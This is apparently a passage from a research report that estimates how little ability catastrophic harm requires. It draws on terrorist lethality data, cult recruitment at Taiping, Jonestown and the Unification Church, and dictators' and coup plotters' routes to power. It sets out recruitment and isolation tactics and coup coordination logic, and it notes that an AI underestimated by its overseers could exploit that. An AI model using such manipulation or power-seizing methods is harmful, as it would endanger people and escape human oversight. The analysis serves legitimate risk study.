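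The effect on deaths is smaller than it first appears. Benmelech and Berrebi write that an educated bomber kills roughly four to six more people than an uneducated one when both attack a large city. But those numbers come from only one part of their model. For an educated bomber, the model subtracts 2.34 deaths wherever the attack takes place and adds 3.99 if it is in a large city. The difference between educated and uneducated bombers in a large city is therefore

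3.99 − 2.34 = 1.65 deaths.

Without the bombers who failed, the same calculation gives a difference of about 1.2 deaths (5.83 − 4.68). The individual estimates are imprecise, so the true difference could be much larger or smaller. Still, one or two extra deaths is substantial compared with the average of 6.2 for attacks in large cities.

The organizations didn't assign bombers at random, which makes these results harder to interpret. A 25-year-old was 28 percentage points more likely than an 18-year-old to get a target in a large city, and educated bombers were less likely to get military targets. Benmelech and Berrebi tried to adjust for this, but they accept that they can't rule out that commanders gave older recruits missions with less risk of capture. Maturity, commitment and fluency in Hebrew could also explain some of the effect. The deadliest lone bomber in their data, who killed 29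 people, had only finished high school.

About two-thirds of the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001 had pursued academic studies, and at least seven had formal flight training. This fits the theory that organizations use more capable people for harder missions. Such missions can depend on ability, since a plan that needs pilots fails without them, however devoted everyone else is.

Within a given type of attack, more able attackers do somewhat more harm, mainly because they are less likely to fail. But none of the bombers, educated or not, killed close to a thousand people. Other people had recruited them, equipped them and chosen their targets. Differences between organizations may therefore help explain why some groups kill many more people than others.

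### Which organizations kill the most people?

*The Nature of the Beast* (Asal and Rethemeyer, 2008) looked for features of terrorist organizations that predict how many people they kill. According to *Database Spotlight* from START, a consortium of terrorism researchers based at the University of Maryland, the data set covers 395 organizations active between 1998 and 2005. Only 39 percent of these organizations killed anyone.

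Four features of an organization predicted deaths: its size, ideology, control of territory and connections to other groups. Its age, the character of the country it was based in and sponsorship by a state did not. A state sponsor can provide money and weapons, but sponsors also restrain the groups they support because they don't want to be blamed for a massacre.

Asal and Rethemeyer later repeated the analysis with Brian Phillips on a larger data set, yearly records of more than 500 organizations between 1998 and 2007 (*Friends, Enemies, and Rivals*, 2013). Their model estimates the logarithm of expected deaths, so a coefficient *b* means that one more unit of a feature multiplies expected deaths by *e*^*b*. In the version that fits the data best, the coefficient for each ally is 0.074. Since *e*^0.074 is about 1.08, each additional ally is associated with expected deaths about 8 percent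 higher.

| Feature | Change in expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| One more ally | 8% more |
| One more rival group | 28% more |
| Ten times as many members | 13% more |
| Involvement in smuggling | 48% more |
| Both religious and ethnic nationalist aims | About twice as many |
| Control of territory | No clear effect |
| State sponsorship | No clear effect |

A group's size has a surprisingly small effect on how many people it kills. A group with over 10,000 members would kill only about 40 percent more people than an otherwise similar group with under 100. The true effect could be larger, because the researchers counted groups of unknown size as small. Bigger groups also tend to have more allies, but the 40 percent excludes that benefit because the model estimates it separately.

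Control of territory predicted deaths in 2008 but had no clear effect in 2013, perhaps because the effects of territory and size are hard to separate. In related work, START reports that large groups are often the ones with territory, and that groups are most likely to cause over 100 battle deaths in a year when they are large, well connected and in control of territory.

It's also unclear whether having allies and rivals makes groups deadlier. Asal and colleagues argue that it does, because allies share weapons and knowledge, and rivals push each other to commit more spectacular attacks. But killing many people may itself attract allies and make enemies. And large groups seem to be deadlier mainly because they attack more often. A single attack by a large, experienced group is no more likely to be very deadly than one by a small, new group.

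None of the features in these models is a trait of the leader's mind, because the researchers had no measure of leaders' ability. The models are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that followers and connections matter more than intelligence. Leaders who are good at judging people may build larger groups and find more allies, in which case some of the apparent effect of size and alliances is an effect of ability.

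### Thousands of deaths, and no fallen government

Attacks on the scale of 2001 are extremely rare. According to START figures published by Medical News Today, al-Qaeda was responsible, or suspected of being responsible, for 84 attacks between 1998 and its leader's death in 2011. These were under 1 percent of all terrorist attacks in the period but caused over 20 percent of the deaths, at least 4,299 in all. One morning in September accounts for about 70 percent of al-Qaeda's total. Its other attacks killed about 16 people each on average. More than 600 other groups were active in those years, and none of them killed thousands in a single operation. (How much al-Qaeda's one success owed to luck and repeated attempts is a separate question.)

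Terrorists have been even less successful at taking power. *How Terrorist Groups End*, a 2008 study from RAND, an American research organization, finds that most groups since 1968 ended because they joined the political process or because police and intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members. About one in ten of the groups that ended had achieved their aims, and groups with fewer than a thousand members rarely won.

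Some groups that governments call terrorist have overthrown a state. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which was on the American list of terrorist organizations, led the offensive that toppled the Syrian government in December 2024. It had an army of thousands and had governed part of the country for years, so its victory is poor evidence of what a few plotters could do.

The September 11 attacks led indirectly to the fall of the Afghan and Iraqi governments, because the United States invaded both countries. The wars that followed killed many times more people than the hijackers had. A small group can therefore cause far more harm than it could inflict itself if it provokes a powerful state into acting. This matters for the capability floor because provoking a government takes less ability than defeating one. But the provoker has little control over what happens next. Al-Qaeda lost its base in Afghanistan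 within months, and the American government it had attacked survived.

Terrorism therefore supports a limited version of the argument from dangerous humans. Small groups of people without exceptional intelligence can kill thousands, though they seldom do, and such attacks alone have not brought down a state. The one group that killed thousands in a single operation had half a million dollars, trained pilots and a safe base in Afghanistan. Given those advantages, killing thousands requires no more ability than these people had. The evidence here suggests that an agent with McVeigh's skills and almost no help could cause hundreds of casualties.

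## What do cult leaders show?

With enough followers, people of limited ability have caused far more harm than any terrorist group. Hong Xiuquan, a village schoolteacher in southern China, founded a sect whose war against the government, from 1850 to 1864, probably killed at least 20 million people. Jim Jones, an American preacher, had much tighter control over his followers. On one day in 1978, his orders led to more than 900 deaths, nearly all within his own group. Neither man inherited an office or an army, so their careers help show how someone gets followers and how much of the work the followers do.

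### Hong Xiuquan and the Taiping war

Hong's family were Hakka, a minority within the Han Chinese population, and they made sacrifices to pay for his schooling. He came first in a local preliminary round of the examinations China used to choose its officials, then failed the next stage four times, the last in 1843. Fewer than one in a hundred candidates passed, so a typical candidate who tried four times had at least a 96 percent chance of failing every time (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96). Hong was probably brighter than most of his neighbours, but nothing in his record suggests that he was an outstanding scholar.

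After failing a third time, in 1837, Hong collapsed and had visions of an old man in heaven who sent him to kill the demons that had led people astray. Six years later he studied some Christian pamphlets he had picked up in Canton and concluded that the old man was God and that he himself was Jesus's younger brother. The earliest account of his life comes from his cousin Hong Rengan, and the missionary Theodore Hamberg published it in 1854 (My New Life in Asia's *The Visions of Hong Xiuquan* (2014) reprints part of it). In a Victorian magazine's retelling, on Dickens Journals Online, Hong walks slowly and with dignity, and even examination graduates convert. Such stories probably came from believers, some of whom also claimed that he had grown taller, so they are poor evidence of how impressive he was in person.

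Hong's relative Feng Yunshan built the congregation. Feng was an early convert who had also failed the examinations. The two men went to preach in Guangxi province in 1844, but Hong went home after several months and took up teaching again. Feng stayed and founded the God Worshipping Society in the hills. When Hong came back in August 1847, he found about 2,000 converts.

The authorities arrested Feng a few months later, and Hong left Guangxi to join him. While they were away, two poor local farmers, Yang Xiuqing and Xiao Chaogui, took charge. Yang went into trances in which he spoke as God the Father, and Xiao spoke as Jesus. Hong accepted both as genuine when he returned in 1849. By 1850 the sect had between 10,000 and 30,000 members.

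Feng and another convert, Wei Changhui, organized the army that defeated government troops in January 1851. Yang directed successful campaigns in the war that followed. By March 1853 the rebels had taken Nanjing and made it the capital of their Taiping Heavenly Kingdom, which at its height ruled nearly 30 million people. Some followers already knew how to fight. Su Sanniang, an outlaw leader, brought 2,000 soldiers with her. Many southern recruits were miners, who could tunnel under city walls.

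People in southern China also had reasons to rebel that were unrelated to Hong's visions. Lai, Xu and Yang list several in *Property Rights, State Capacity, and Social Capacity*. China's population had tripled in a century while its farmland stagnated, extreme cold had caused natural disasters, and Guangdong had lost much of its trade to Shanghai after the Opium War. The south was also far from Beijing, and the central government had little control there. Villagers who clashed with rival clans, bandits or officials sometimes fled to the God Worshippers for protection. According to a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the historian Stephen Platt, who has written about the last six years of the war, thinks most Taiping supporters were not utopians but wanted relief from a neglectful and corrupt government.

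### Counting the dead

Lai and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 million people died, including from plague. Some estimates exceed 70 million, and a few reach 100 million. The range is wide because no reliable census covers the period and the war destroyed most of the rebels' records. Researchers therefore have to compare population figures from before and after the war, and their estimates depend heavily on what they assume about the people missing from the later figures.

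The same two population counts can give estimates of the loss that differ by a factor of two. Suppose a district had 1 million people in 1850 and 500,000 in 1865. If 200,000 of the missing 500,000 moved elsewhere, 300,000 died. A researcher who assumes that the district would otherwise have grown to 1.1 million finds a shortfall of 600,000, which includes refugees and children who were never born.

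Even the lowest commonly cited estimate of the death toll is thousands of times this report's threshold for a catastrophe. Most of the victims died of famine and disease, and the government's side did much of the killing. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, its army slaughtered the 16,000 people who had survived its siege of Anqing. The regular army was too weak to stop the rebels, so local elites raised militias, and by 1860 the war had reached a stalemate. A quick victory for either side would probably have saved millions of lives. Much of the harm came from a long war that neither side could finish, and it didn't take clever planning to cause it.

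### What Hong contributed

Hong supplied the religion, and with it an authority that other people could use. Yang and Xiao took over the congregation by claiming to speak for members of Hong's heavenly family. This suggests his visions mattered to the followers even when he was hundreds of kilometres away. He also came to identify the demons with China's Manchu rulers, which gave people with many different grievances a common enemy.

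Some rebellion would probably have broken out without Hong, since the Nian rebels in the north and several Muslim groups in the west and southwest also fought the government in these years. But the Taiping war was by far the largest of these conflicts, so Hong's religion may be why his movement became a rival state rather than a regional revolt.

Hong was often a liability as a ruler. After the capture of Nanjing, he withdrew to his palace and governed by proclamation. In 1856 he had Yang murdered, and the purge that followed killed thousands of Yang's supporters. Another leading general, Shi Dakai, feared for his life and left with his troops. The war nevertheless went on for eight more years under other commanders.

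Hong's case is useful evidence about the capability floor because it separates the founder's abilities from the movement's. Hong could leave the work for years, and later neglect his government, because other people kept it going. He didn't need to be a good judge of talent, since Yang and Xiao rose while he was away. So a founder who could not have run a long project himself could still have started this war. But the movement needed organizers and generals, and Hong had them because able people believed in him or found his cause useful.

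Competent followers are also a risk to the leader. Yang's claim to speak as God gave him authority over Hong, and Hong's response deprived the movement of some of its best people. Asahara's preference for devoted helpers weakened Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme, but it may have protected him from rivals.

### Jonestown

Jim Jones founded the Peoples Temple in Indiana in the 1950s and later moved it to California, where he attracted thousands of members and the support of local politicians. In 1977, as journalists investigated reports of abuse, he moved to Jonestown, a settlement his followers had built in the jungle of Guyana. About a thousand people lived there under armed guard. Jones's staff held their passports and censored their letters, and his voice came over the loudspeakers for hours each day. He held rehearsals at which members drank what he told them was poison.

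The American congressman Leo Ryan came to investigate in November 1978. As he was leaving with a few defectors, gunmen from the Temple killed him and four others. Jones then told his followers to take cyanide. That day 918 people died, including about 300 children. Only four of the dead were outsiders. The children had no choice and the adults had armed guards around them, so it is misleading to call this a mass suicide.

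The lowest common estimate of deaths in the Taiping war is more than 20,000 times the number at Jonestown. Jones's abilities are unlikely to explain the difference, since he had held a large organization together for two decades and was probably better at running one than Hong was.

One reason for the difference is that Jones turned the violence on his own group, so the number of deaths could hardly exceed the number of members. His methods of control also kept the group small, because a remote settlement that is hard to leave is just as hard to join. The Taiping armies instead took cities and recruited farmers from the surrounding countryside, so each victory could supply soldiers for the next campaign. One estimate puts their strength at 500,000 in 1852. Hong had much less control over these recruits than Jones had over his followers, and many cared little about his theology, but he only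 needed them to fight the same enemy.

Jones also had no weak state to fight. If he had tried to seize territory, the Guyanese or American authorities could have stopped him quickly. If the two men had changed places, Jones might have started a war in Guangxi, and Hong might have ended up with a small commune in California.

### How groups recruit and hold people

The sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, describe how a small religious group in America gained its first converts. They disguised its name, but Greil and Rudy, in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, identify it as the early Unification Church, whose members later became known as Moonies. Lofland and Stark observed the group from early 1962 to mid-1963 and interviewed converts, their families and people who had shown interest but not joined. They concluded that seven conditions lead to full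 conversion:

1. The person has felt for a long time that his life falls far short of what he wants.
2. He tends to look for religious solutions to his problems.
3. He is dissatisfied with ordinary churches and is searching for something else.
4. He meets the group at a turning point, such as a move, an illness or a failed examination.
5. He forms a close bond with a member, or already has one.
6. He has no close ties outside the group, or none that hold him back.
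7. He spends time with committed members every day.

A recruit's frustrations, religious outlook and turning point come from his own life, and the group mainly has to find him at the right time. Members looked for such people at other groups' religious gatherings, where they pretended to be seekers themselves. According to Lofland and Stark, the group offered these people little if anything better than other unusual religions did. Its members' advantage was "simply that they were on the scene" and could make friends.

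Friendship usually came before belief. A missionary from Korea, whom Lofland and Stark call Miss Lee, first won over a housewife near a university town. The next converts were two of the housewife's neighbours, one neighbour's husband, and his workmate. Miss Lee had grown attached to the founder and his group in Korea while she still disagreed with his message. Lofland and Stark describe the last step in conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". The founder, who was still in Korea, didn't have to win over any of the Americans himself.

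Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge later found an example in Mormon missionary records, reported in *Networks of Faith* (1980). About one in a thousand of the missionaries' calls on strangers led to a conversion, compared with about half of their meetings with people in the home of a Mormon friend or relative. Part of this difference must come from selection, because people invite friends who already seem interested, but the selection would have to be very strong to explain a 500-fold difference.

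Isolation removes the people who might talk a recruit out of joining. One newly married student was close to converting, but his wife was unhappy with the group, and he chose her. For months afterward, he still thought the message was probably true. A German immigrant didn't tell his mother until long after he had joined. She disowned him, which left him with one less reason to leave. Often the group didn't need to isolate its recruits, because they already had few close friends.

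Commitment grows in steps. Lofland and Stark distinguish people who merely professed belief from those who gave the group their time and money. Miss Lee's first converts believed for many months without doing much about it, and became fully committed only after she moved in with two of them, a few dozen yards from two others. Another woman moved into the group's shared housing only after 11 months of persuasion. Within two months she was completely devoted, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

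Some commitments also make leaving dangerous. The government required Chinese men to shave their foreheads and wear a braid, and Taiping men did neither, so anyone could see they were rebels. Members of the Peoples Temple gave the group their savings and homes, and some signed false confessions that Jones could use against them.

There is some evidence that groups last longer when they demand more of their members. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 American communes from before the Civil War and found that the long-lived ones had generally required more sacrifice and investment. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) studied 83 communes and found that religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but secular ones did not. Strict rules may work partly by keeping out people who would have left anyway.

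Over time members come to depend on the group. Miss Lee's converts lived together and pooled their wages, and the God Worshippers also had a common treasury. Anyone who left such a group could lose their home, income and friends at once. Members also keep each other in line. When one of Miss Lee's early converts began to doubt, the others talked the convert through what they called an attack of Satan. In a recording of the last meeting at Jonestown, a member named Christine Miller argues that the children deserve to live. Jones answers her, but other members shout her down.

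Lofland and Stark had complete information on only 15 of 21 converts and built their model from the same people it was meant to explain. Breschel notes in an encyclopedia entry that Lofland later said the model was not meant for wider application. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the model on a Buddhist movement in America and found support mainly for the importance of personal bonds and intensive contact. The recruit's earlier frustrations may therefore matter less than Lofland and Stark thought.

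### How many people join and stay?

These methods fail with most people. Miss Lee gained five fully committed converts in her first two years in America. The group gained 15 more by mid-1963 and had over 150 members by the end of 1964. Lofland and Stark do not say how many people it approached.

Eileen Barker's *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) gives a better idea of the success rate by following about a thousand people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years, so fewer than 5 percent became lasting members. At that rate, a group would need more than 200,000 attendees to gain 10,000 lasting members, and attendees are already a small fraction of the people it approaches.

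Hong's movement reached at least 10,000 members within about six years of Feng's first preaching in Guangxi, then grew much faster during the war. Winning converts one at a time probably doesn't explain this growth. People joined with their relatives or fled to the rebels for safety, and the army took in people from the places it conquered. Patient recruitment can produce a committed core, but a movement of hundreds of thousands seems to need a crisis that gives many people a reason to join at once.

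### What the leader needs to be good at

Little of this work requires a leader with high general intelligence. Someone must provide a message that recruits find meaningful, and quick answers to their doubts can help. One of the most intellectual converts had not reconciled the doctrine with his reason, but he stayed, partly because Miss Lee kept answering his questions. Intelligence probably matters more for managing money, dealing with the authorities and fighting a war, but followers can do these things for the leader.

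Making friends and noticing when someone has doubts take social skill and a lot of time, but ordinary members can do most of this work. Members make growing commitments and become dependent largely because they live together, and they can keep pressuring one another when the leader is absent. Miss Lee's group gave the highest priority to getting interested people to move in, because believers who stayed away usually did nothing for the cause.

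## What do founders of dictatorships show?

Hong Xiuquan's movement had to build its own army and government, but founders of dictatorships can take over a state that already has both. Conservative politicians made Adolf Hitler chancellor of Germany, Joseph Stalin rose through an office in the Soviet Communist Party, and Idi Amin seized Uganda with the army he commanded. More powerful people had given each man his position because they thought he would be useful, and they overestimated how well they could control him.

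### Hitler's appointment

Hitler's party won 37 percent of the vote in July 1932, which made it the largest in parliament but left it well short of a majority. The conservative chancellor, Franz von Papen, offered to make Hitler vice chancellor, but Hitler insisted on being chancellor. By the end of the year this looked like a mistake, because the party had lost two million votes in a second election and was running out of money.

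A quarrel among the conservatives rescued Hitler. General Kurt von Schleicher had replaced Papen as chancellor, and Papen wanted to return to power. He negotiated with Hitler and then persuaded President Paul von Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. The new cabinet had only two other Nazis, and Papen, now vice chancellor, boasted that the conservatives would have Hitler squeezed into a corner within two months. Papen later scored 134 on Gilbert's test at Nuremberg, so low general intelligence probably doesn't explain his mistake.

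Papen had focused on how few ministers were Nazis and paid too little attention to what they controlled. One of the two Nazi ministers, Hermann Göring, took charge of the police in Prussia, where about three in five Germans lived, and enrolled tens of thousands of Nazi stormtroopers as auxiliaries. After an arsonist burned the parliament building in February, Hindenburg suspended civil liberties by decree, using emergency powers that earlier chancellors had also relied on. In March, with the Communist deputies in jail or in hiding, parliament let the cabinet make laws without it. Most civil servants kept their jobs and applied the new laws.

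Hitler had contributed a mass party, a gift for public speaking and a refusal to settle for less than the chancellorship. The office gave him control of the police and the law. The conservatives had also assumed that Hindenburg could dismiss him if necessary, but Hindenburg died in August 1934. Hitler took over the presidency as well, and the army swore an oath to him personally.

### Stalin's secretariat

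The Communist Party made Stalin its General Secretary in April 1922. His staff kept the personnel files and assigned officials to thousands of posts a year, work that better-known revolutionaries considered dull.

The job let Stalin shape the bodies that were supposed to supervise him. His secretariat had great influence over who became a provincial party secretary. Provincial secretaries largely decided who went to party congresses, where delegates elected the Central Committee, which chose the party's leaders. Provincial secretaries who owed their posts to Stalin therefore had good reason to send delegates who would keep him in office. He could keep placing people for years before a vote tested their loyalty.

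Between strokes in December 1922 and January 1923, Lenin, who led the party, dictated notes warning that Stalin had gathered enormous power and urging his comrades to remove him as General Secretary. The leadership considered the notes in May 1924, after Lenin's death. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, two of its most senior members, defended Stalin because they were more afraid of Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army through the civil war. When they turned against Stalin the following year, they lost the main vote at the party congress by 559 to 65. By the end of 1929, Stalin had also defeated Nikolai Bukharin, who had sided with him against Zinoviev and Kamenev.

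### Amin's coup

Idi Amin had little schooling. He joined Britain's colonial army in 1946 and was one of the first Ugandans to become an officer. Shortly before independence in 1962, troops under his command killed civilians during an operation against cattle raiders. Milton Obote, who was about to lead the new country, let him off with a reprimand.

Four years later Obote sent Amin's troops to drive out Uganda's ceremonial president, and promoted Amin to command the army. Amin used the post to recruit men from his home region and from southern Sudan. By 1970 Obote distrusted him. In January 1971 Obote flew to a conference in Singapore, reportedly after ordering Amin's arrest. While he was away, soldiers loyal to Amin took control of the capital, and a warrant officer announced on the radio that the army was handing power to Amin.

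Amin had spent years making the right soldiers depend on him, but his command gave him the means. Obote mistakenly kept treating him as a tool to use against other people long after Amin had enough men to act for himself.

### How often coups succeed

Coups are common enough for researchers to study statistically. The political scientist Naunihal Singh found that 80 percent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67 percent of those in Latin America had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000 (quoted in Anderson, 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*).

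Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, 227 (49.7 percent) of which succeeded. They define an attempt as an illegal and overt effort by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to unseat the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Amin's takeover fits this definition, but his fall in 1979 does not, because the Tanzanian army overthrew him.

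A success rate of one half is remarkably high compared with the record of terrorist groups. But plotters inside a state start with soldiers and access that terrorists lack, and the figure leaves out plots that never reached the point of action. Powell and Thyne rejected 167 events from earlier lists because nobody had openly tried to take control. Counting all of these as failures would lower the success rate to 227 out of 624, or 36 percent, and many other plots must have collapsed without anyone reporting them. (Some of the 167 may be inventions, since governments sometimes make up plots to justify repression.)

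Plotters also choose when to act. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept. Suppose success is worth *G* to a plotter and failure costs him *L*. An attempt with a probability *p* of success is worth making if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

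If a plotting officer cares equally about the gain from success and the loss from failure, he acts once his chances reach one half. About half of such attempts would succeed, even if a plotter had almost no chance on an ordinary day, so the success rate is a poor guide to how an officer picked at random would do.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh analysed 471 coup attempts and grouped them by their leaders' rank. Attempts from the top usually involve generals. Majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead attempts from the middle. Attempts from the bottom involve captains, junior officers and enlisted men. Almost 70 percent of attempts from the top succeeded. Attempts from the middle succeeded less often, and those from the bottom least often.

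Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar pattern in data from 1950 to 2017. They separate "elite officers", who already belong to the political leadership or head a branch of the armed forces, from "combat officers", a group that includes everyone else in the military who leads a coup. Their rates imply these numbers of successes:

| Leaders of the attempt | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
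|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29.0% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48.0% |

This division depends more on political position than on rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser led a coup in Egypt as a colonel in 1952 and another in 1954, when he was a member of the ruling junta. Albrecht and colleagues class the first as a combat officer coup and the second as an elite officer coup.

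Differences in risk could explain part of the gap. A general who already lives well might have three times as much to lose from failure as to gain from success, so he would wait for a 75 percent chance of success (3/(3 + 1)). A sergeant with less to lose might act at 29 percent. But risk is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since a general can also do much more to make a coup succeed.

### Ten commanders and a radio station

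Singh explains the advantage of rank by treating a coup as a coordination problem, in which each person will act only if he expects enough others to act too. Officers want to avoid joining the losing side or starting a civil war. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). An officer may therefore join a coup he dislikes because he expects it to succeed.

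Suppose ten commanders control the troops around a capital, and each will join a coup only if he expects at least five of the other nine to join. If they all expect the others to join, all ten do and the coup succeeds. It fails if they all expect the others to stay out, because then nobody joins. The coup can therefore succeed or fail with the same commanders, weapons and opinions of the president.

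A general now announces on the radio that the whole army is behind him. A commander may suspect that he is lying. But the commander also knows that the other nine have heard the broadcast, that a general could plausibly have won them over, and that each of them is wondering what the rest will do. Say he now gives each of the others a 70 percent chance of joining, independently of one another. The chance that at least five will join is

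P(at least 5 of 9) = Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9−*k*), summed from *k* = 5 to 9,

which is about 90 percent. He joins, the others reason the same way, and the general's claim becomes true.

If a sergeant reads out the same words, the commanders have little reason to think he speaks for anyone important, and they know their colleagues will doubt it too. If each commander gives the others only a 30 percent chance of joining, the chance of five or more joining is about 10 percent, so no one does. A moderate difference in the commanders' beliefs about each other therefore decides who governs the country.

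This is why plotters try to seize the main radio station. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that they have to convince the armed forces that nearly everyone supports the coup and that any resistance is minor. Singh calls this "making a fact". Claiming that the coup has already won is more useful to them than giving a speech about the government's crimes.

High rank may also help because senior officers command more force, as Sutton (2016) points out in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book. Suppose three of the ten commanders are the general's own subordinates and will obey him. Each of the other seven then needs to expect only two of the remaining six to join. Even if a commander gives each of those six a 30 percent chance of joining, the chance that at least two will join is 58 percent. Success rates by rank can't distinguish this effect from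 that of a believable broadcast, but both depend on the general's position and don't require him to be cleverer than the sergeant.

Samuel Doe was a sergeant who had not finished secondary school when, in April 1980, he and a small group of other enlisted men broke into the Liberian president's mansion, killed him and took power. The president's death changed what everyone expected, because his supporters no longer had an obvious person to rally around. Many ordinary soldiers also had little loyalty to a government that descendants of American settlers had dominated for over a century. In 1985 Doe's former army commander, Thomas Quiwonkpa, announced on the radio that he had overthrown Doe. Quiwonkpa had the more credible rank, but Doe was still alive and went on the air himself later that day, and his troops defeated the coup.

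Other failed coups suggest that Singh overstates the importance of broadcasts. Four of the six earlier coup attempts in Turkey had succeeded, but the one in July 2016 failed even though the plotters took over a major television station. They were mid-level officers, as Esen and Gumuscu (2017) note, and they faced a president who could call his own mass following into the streets. Orbach describes how President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds a Ghanaian attempt in 1967 in which the plotters controlled the messaging until loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

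A coup can also fail when senior officers favor it. According to The Strategy Bridge, the senior Soviet officers all supported the coup of August 1991. In Singh's account, Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded people that the plotters were weak and that their troops were deserting, and the plotters lost confidence. In Japan in 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some of the army's leaders were sympathetic. The officers lost their chance of success when the emperor, whom the soldiers considered divine, ordered the army to put them down.

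Orbach uses the Japanese case to argue that ideology matters more than Singh allows, and objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. These are good reasons to doubt that a broadcast usually decides the outcome. But they fit the general idea of a coordination problem quite well, because a shared belief about whom soldiers must obey also affects what each soldier expects the others to do.

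### How a state multiplies harm

Powell and Thyne observe that most coup attempts are bloodless. Some lead to freer government. Albrecht and colleagues find that in dictatorships, coups by combat officers roughly double the chance of a transition to democracy over the next few years. Mass killing requires a ruler who wants it, or accepts it to get something else, and a state that will carry it out.

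Stalin's police operation against "anti-Soviet elements" shows the process in detail. The order of 30 July 1937 set regional quotas totalling about 76,000 people to shoot and 193,000 to send to camps. Local police drew up lists, partly from files they already had. Panels of three officials sentenced people without a proper trial, and the police used existing prisons, trains and camps. Regional officials asked for larger quotas, and Moscow usually agreed. When the operation ended in late 1938, the police had shot about 387,000 people, five times the original quota.

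Stalin approved the plan and many of the increases, but thousands of officials found the victims and worked out how to transport them. Many of these officials were eager to please their superiors or afraid of seeming soft. A ruler can order ten times as many killings with no more effort, though carrying out the order can be much harder. The number of deaths therefore depended mainly on what Stalin wanted and what his officials could do.

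Comparing the same man before and after he gained power is a good way to separate the effects of his abilities from those of his office. In 1932, political street fighting in Germany killed at most a few hundred people, including those killed by Hitler's opponents. In 1942, when Hitler controlled the German state and much of Europe, his regime murdered more than two million Jews. He had gained experience in those ten years, but far too little to explain the difference.

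Hitler's orders also had different results in countries where local officials behaved differently. In the Netherlands, where civil servants kept a thorough population register and mostly cooperated with the occupation, about three-quarters of the Jews died. In Denmark, where the government had refused to introduce anti-Jewish laws, more than 90 percent escaped, most of them by boat to Sweden. Geography explains part of this gap, since the Dutch had no neutral country a short boat trip away, but it would be hard to explain the gap by anything about Hitler's mind.

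The harm a dictator does also depends on the size of the state. Estimates of the number of people killed under Amin range from under 100,000 to 500,000, in a country of about ten million. If the number was 300,000, that was 3 percent of the population. The same share of the Soviet Union's population in 1937 would have been nearly five million people. Amin killed fewer people than Stalin, but he had a much smaller and poorer state to work with, so we can't conclude that he was less able or less brutal.

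These cases strongly support the premise that things other than general intelligence do most of the work, at least once someone holds a state.

### What the office does not explain

Other men held similar posts and did not become dictators. Papen and Schleicher each became chancellor in the year before Hitler did, and each lost the post within months. Nikolai Krestinsky ran the Communist Party's secretariat from 1919 to 1921 and sat on the party's two top committees, as Stalin later did. He lost all three positions, and Stalin eventually had him shot.

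Unlike Hitler, Papen and Schleicher had no mass party behind them, and Krestinsky served while Lenin was still healthy. But Hitler had built much of his party's support himself, and Stalin saw how to use Lenin's illness, so skill as well as circumstances probably accounts for some of the difference in outcome.

Stalin is the clearest example, because his rivals were exceptionally able. Trotsky had organized a victorious army, and Bukharin was one of the party's leading theorists. Stalin joined one group against another, took moderate positions while his opponents attacked each other, and forced the decisive votes once he had the delegates. He had to judge whom each rival feared most and keep to a strategy for years, and IQ tests measure little of either ability. Amin was a much worse administrator than Stalin, but he outmanoeuvred Obote, an experienced politician, and then survived eight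 years of plots.

Seeming unimpressive may have helped these men. Trotsky dismissed Stalin as a mediocrity, German conservatives saw Hitler as an agitator they could use, and Obote considered Amin a simple soldier. People tend to take fewer precautions against someone they look down on. An AI below human level might benefit from the same mistake, but only if it had abilities its overseers had overlooked.

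Someone who already controls a state therefore needs much less ability to cause catastrophic harm than someone who must first gain control of one. An agent that loses track of long tasks would have found it particularly hard to rise to power as Stalin did. His staff could keep records of where thousands of officials worked and who had recommended them, but he still had to decide which rival to turn on next.

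## How much was owed to persistence and luck?

In November 1923 Adolf Hitler tried to seize power in Munich and failed. Police shot dead the man marching arm in arm with him. Hitler served about nine months of a lenient prison sentence and became chancellor in 1933. His rise took persistence, but it also depended on his luck in surviving the failed coup.

Historians mostly write about people who succeeded, and not about someone equally stubborn who marched a foot to one side that day. This selection effect again makes persistence look more effective than it is, and correcting for it requires counting the failures too.

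### Counting the failures

Armed groups often fail before anyone outside their district has heard of them. Janet Lewis (2012), in *How Rebellion Begins*, studied every rebel group that had formed in Uganda since 1986, including those that scholars usually omit because they collapsed too early to leave a historical record. *Kinship and insurgency* (2020), an account of a talk Lewis gave, reports that there were 16 such groups. Only four met even the low bar for being "viable", which was keeping at least 100 troops in the country for more than three months. Lewis argues that networks of ethnic kinship helped the successful groups grow. If she is right, the same leader could have succeeded in one part of Uganda and failed in another.

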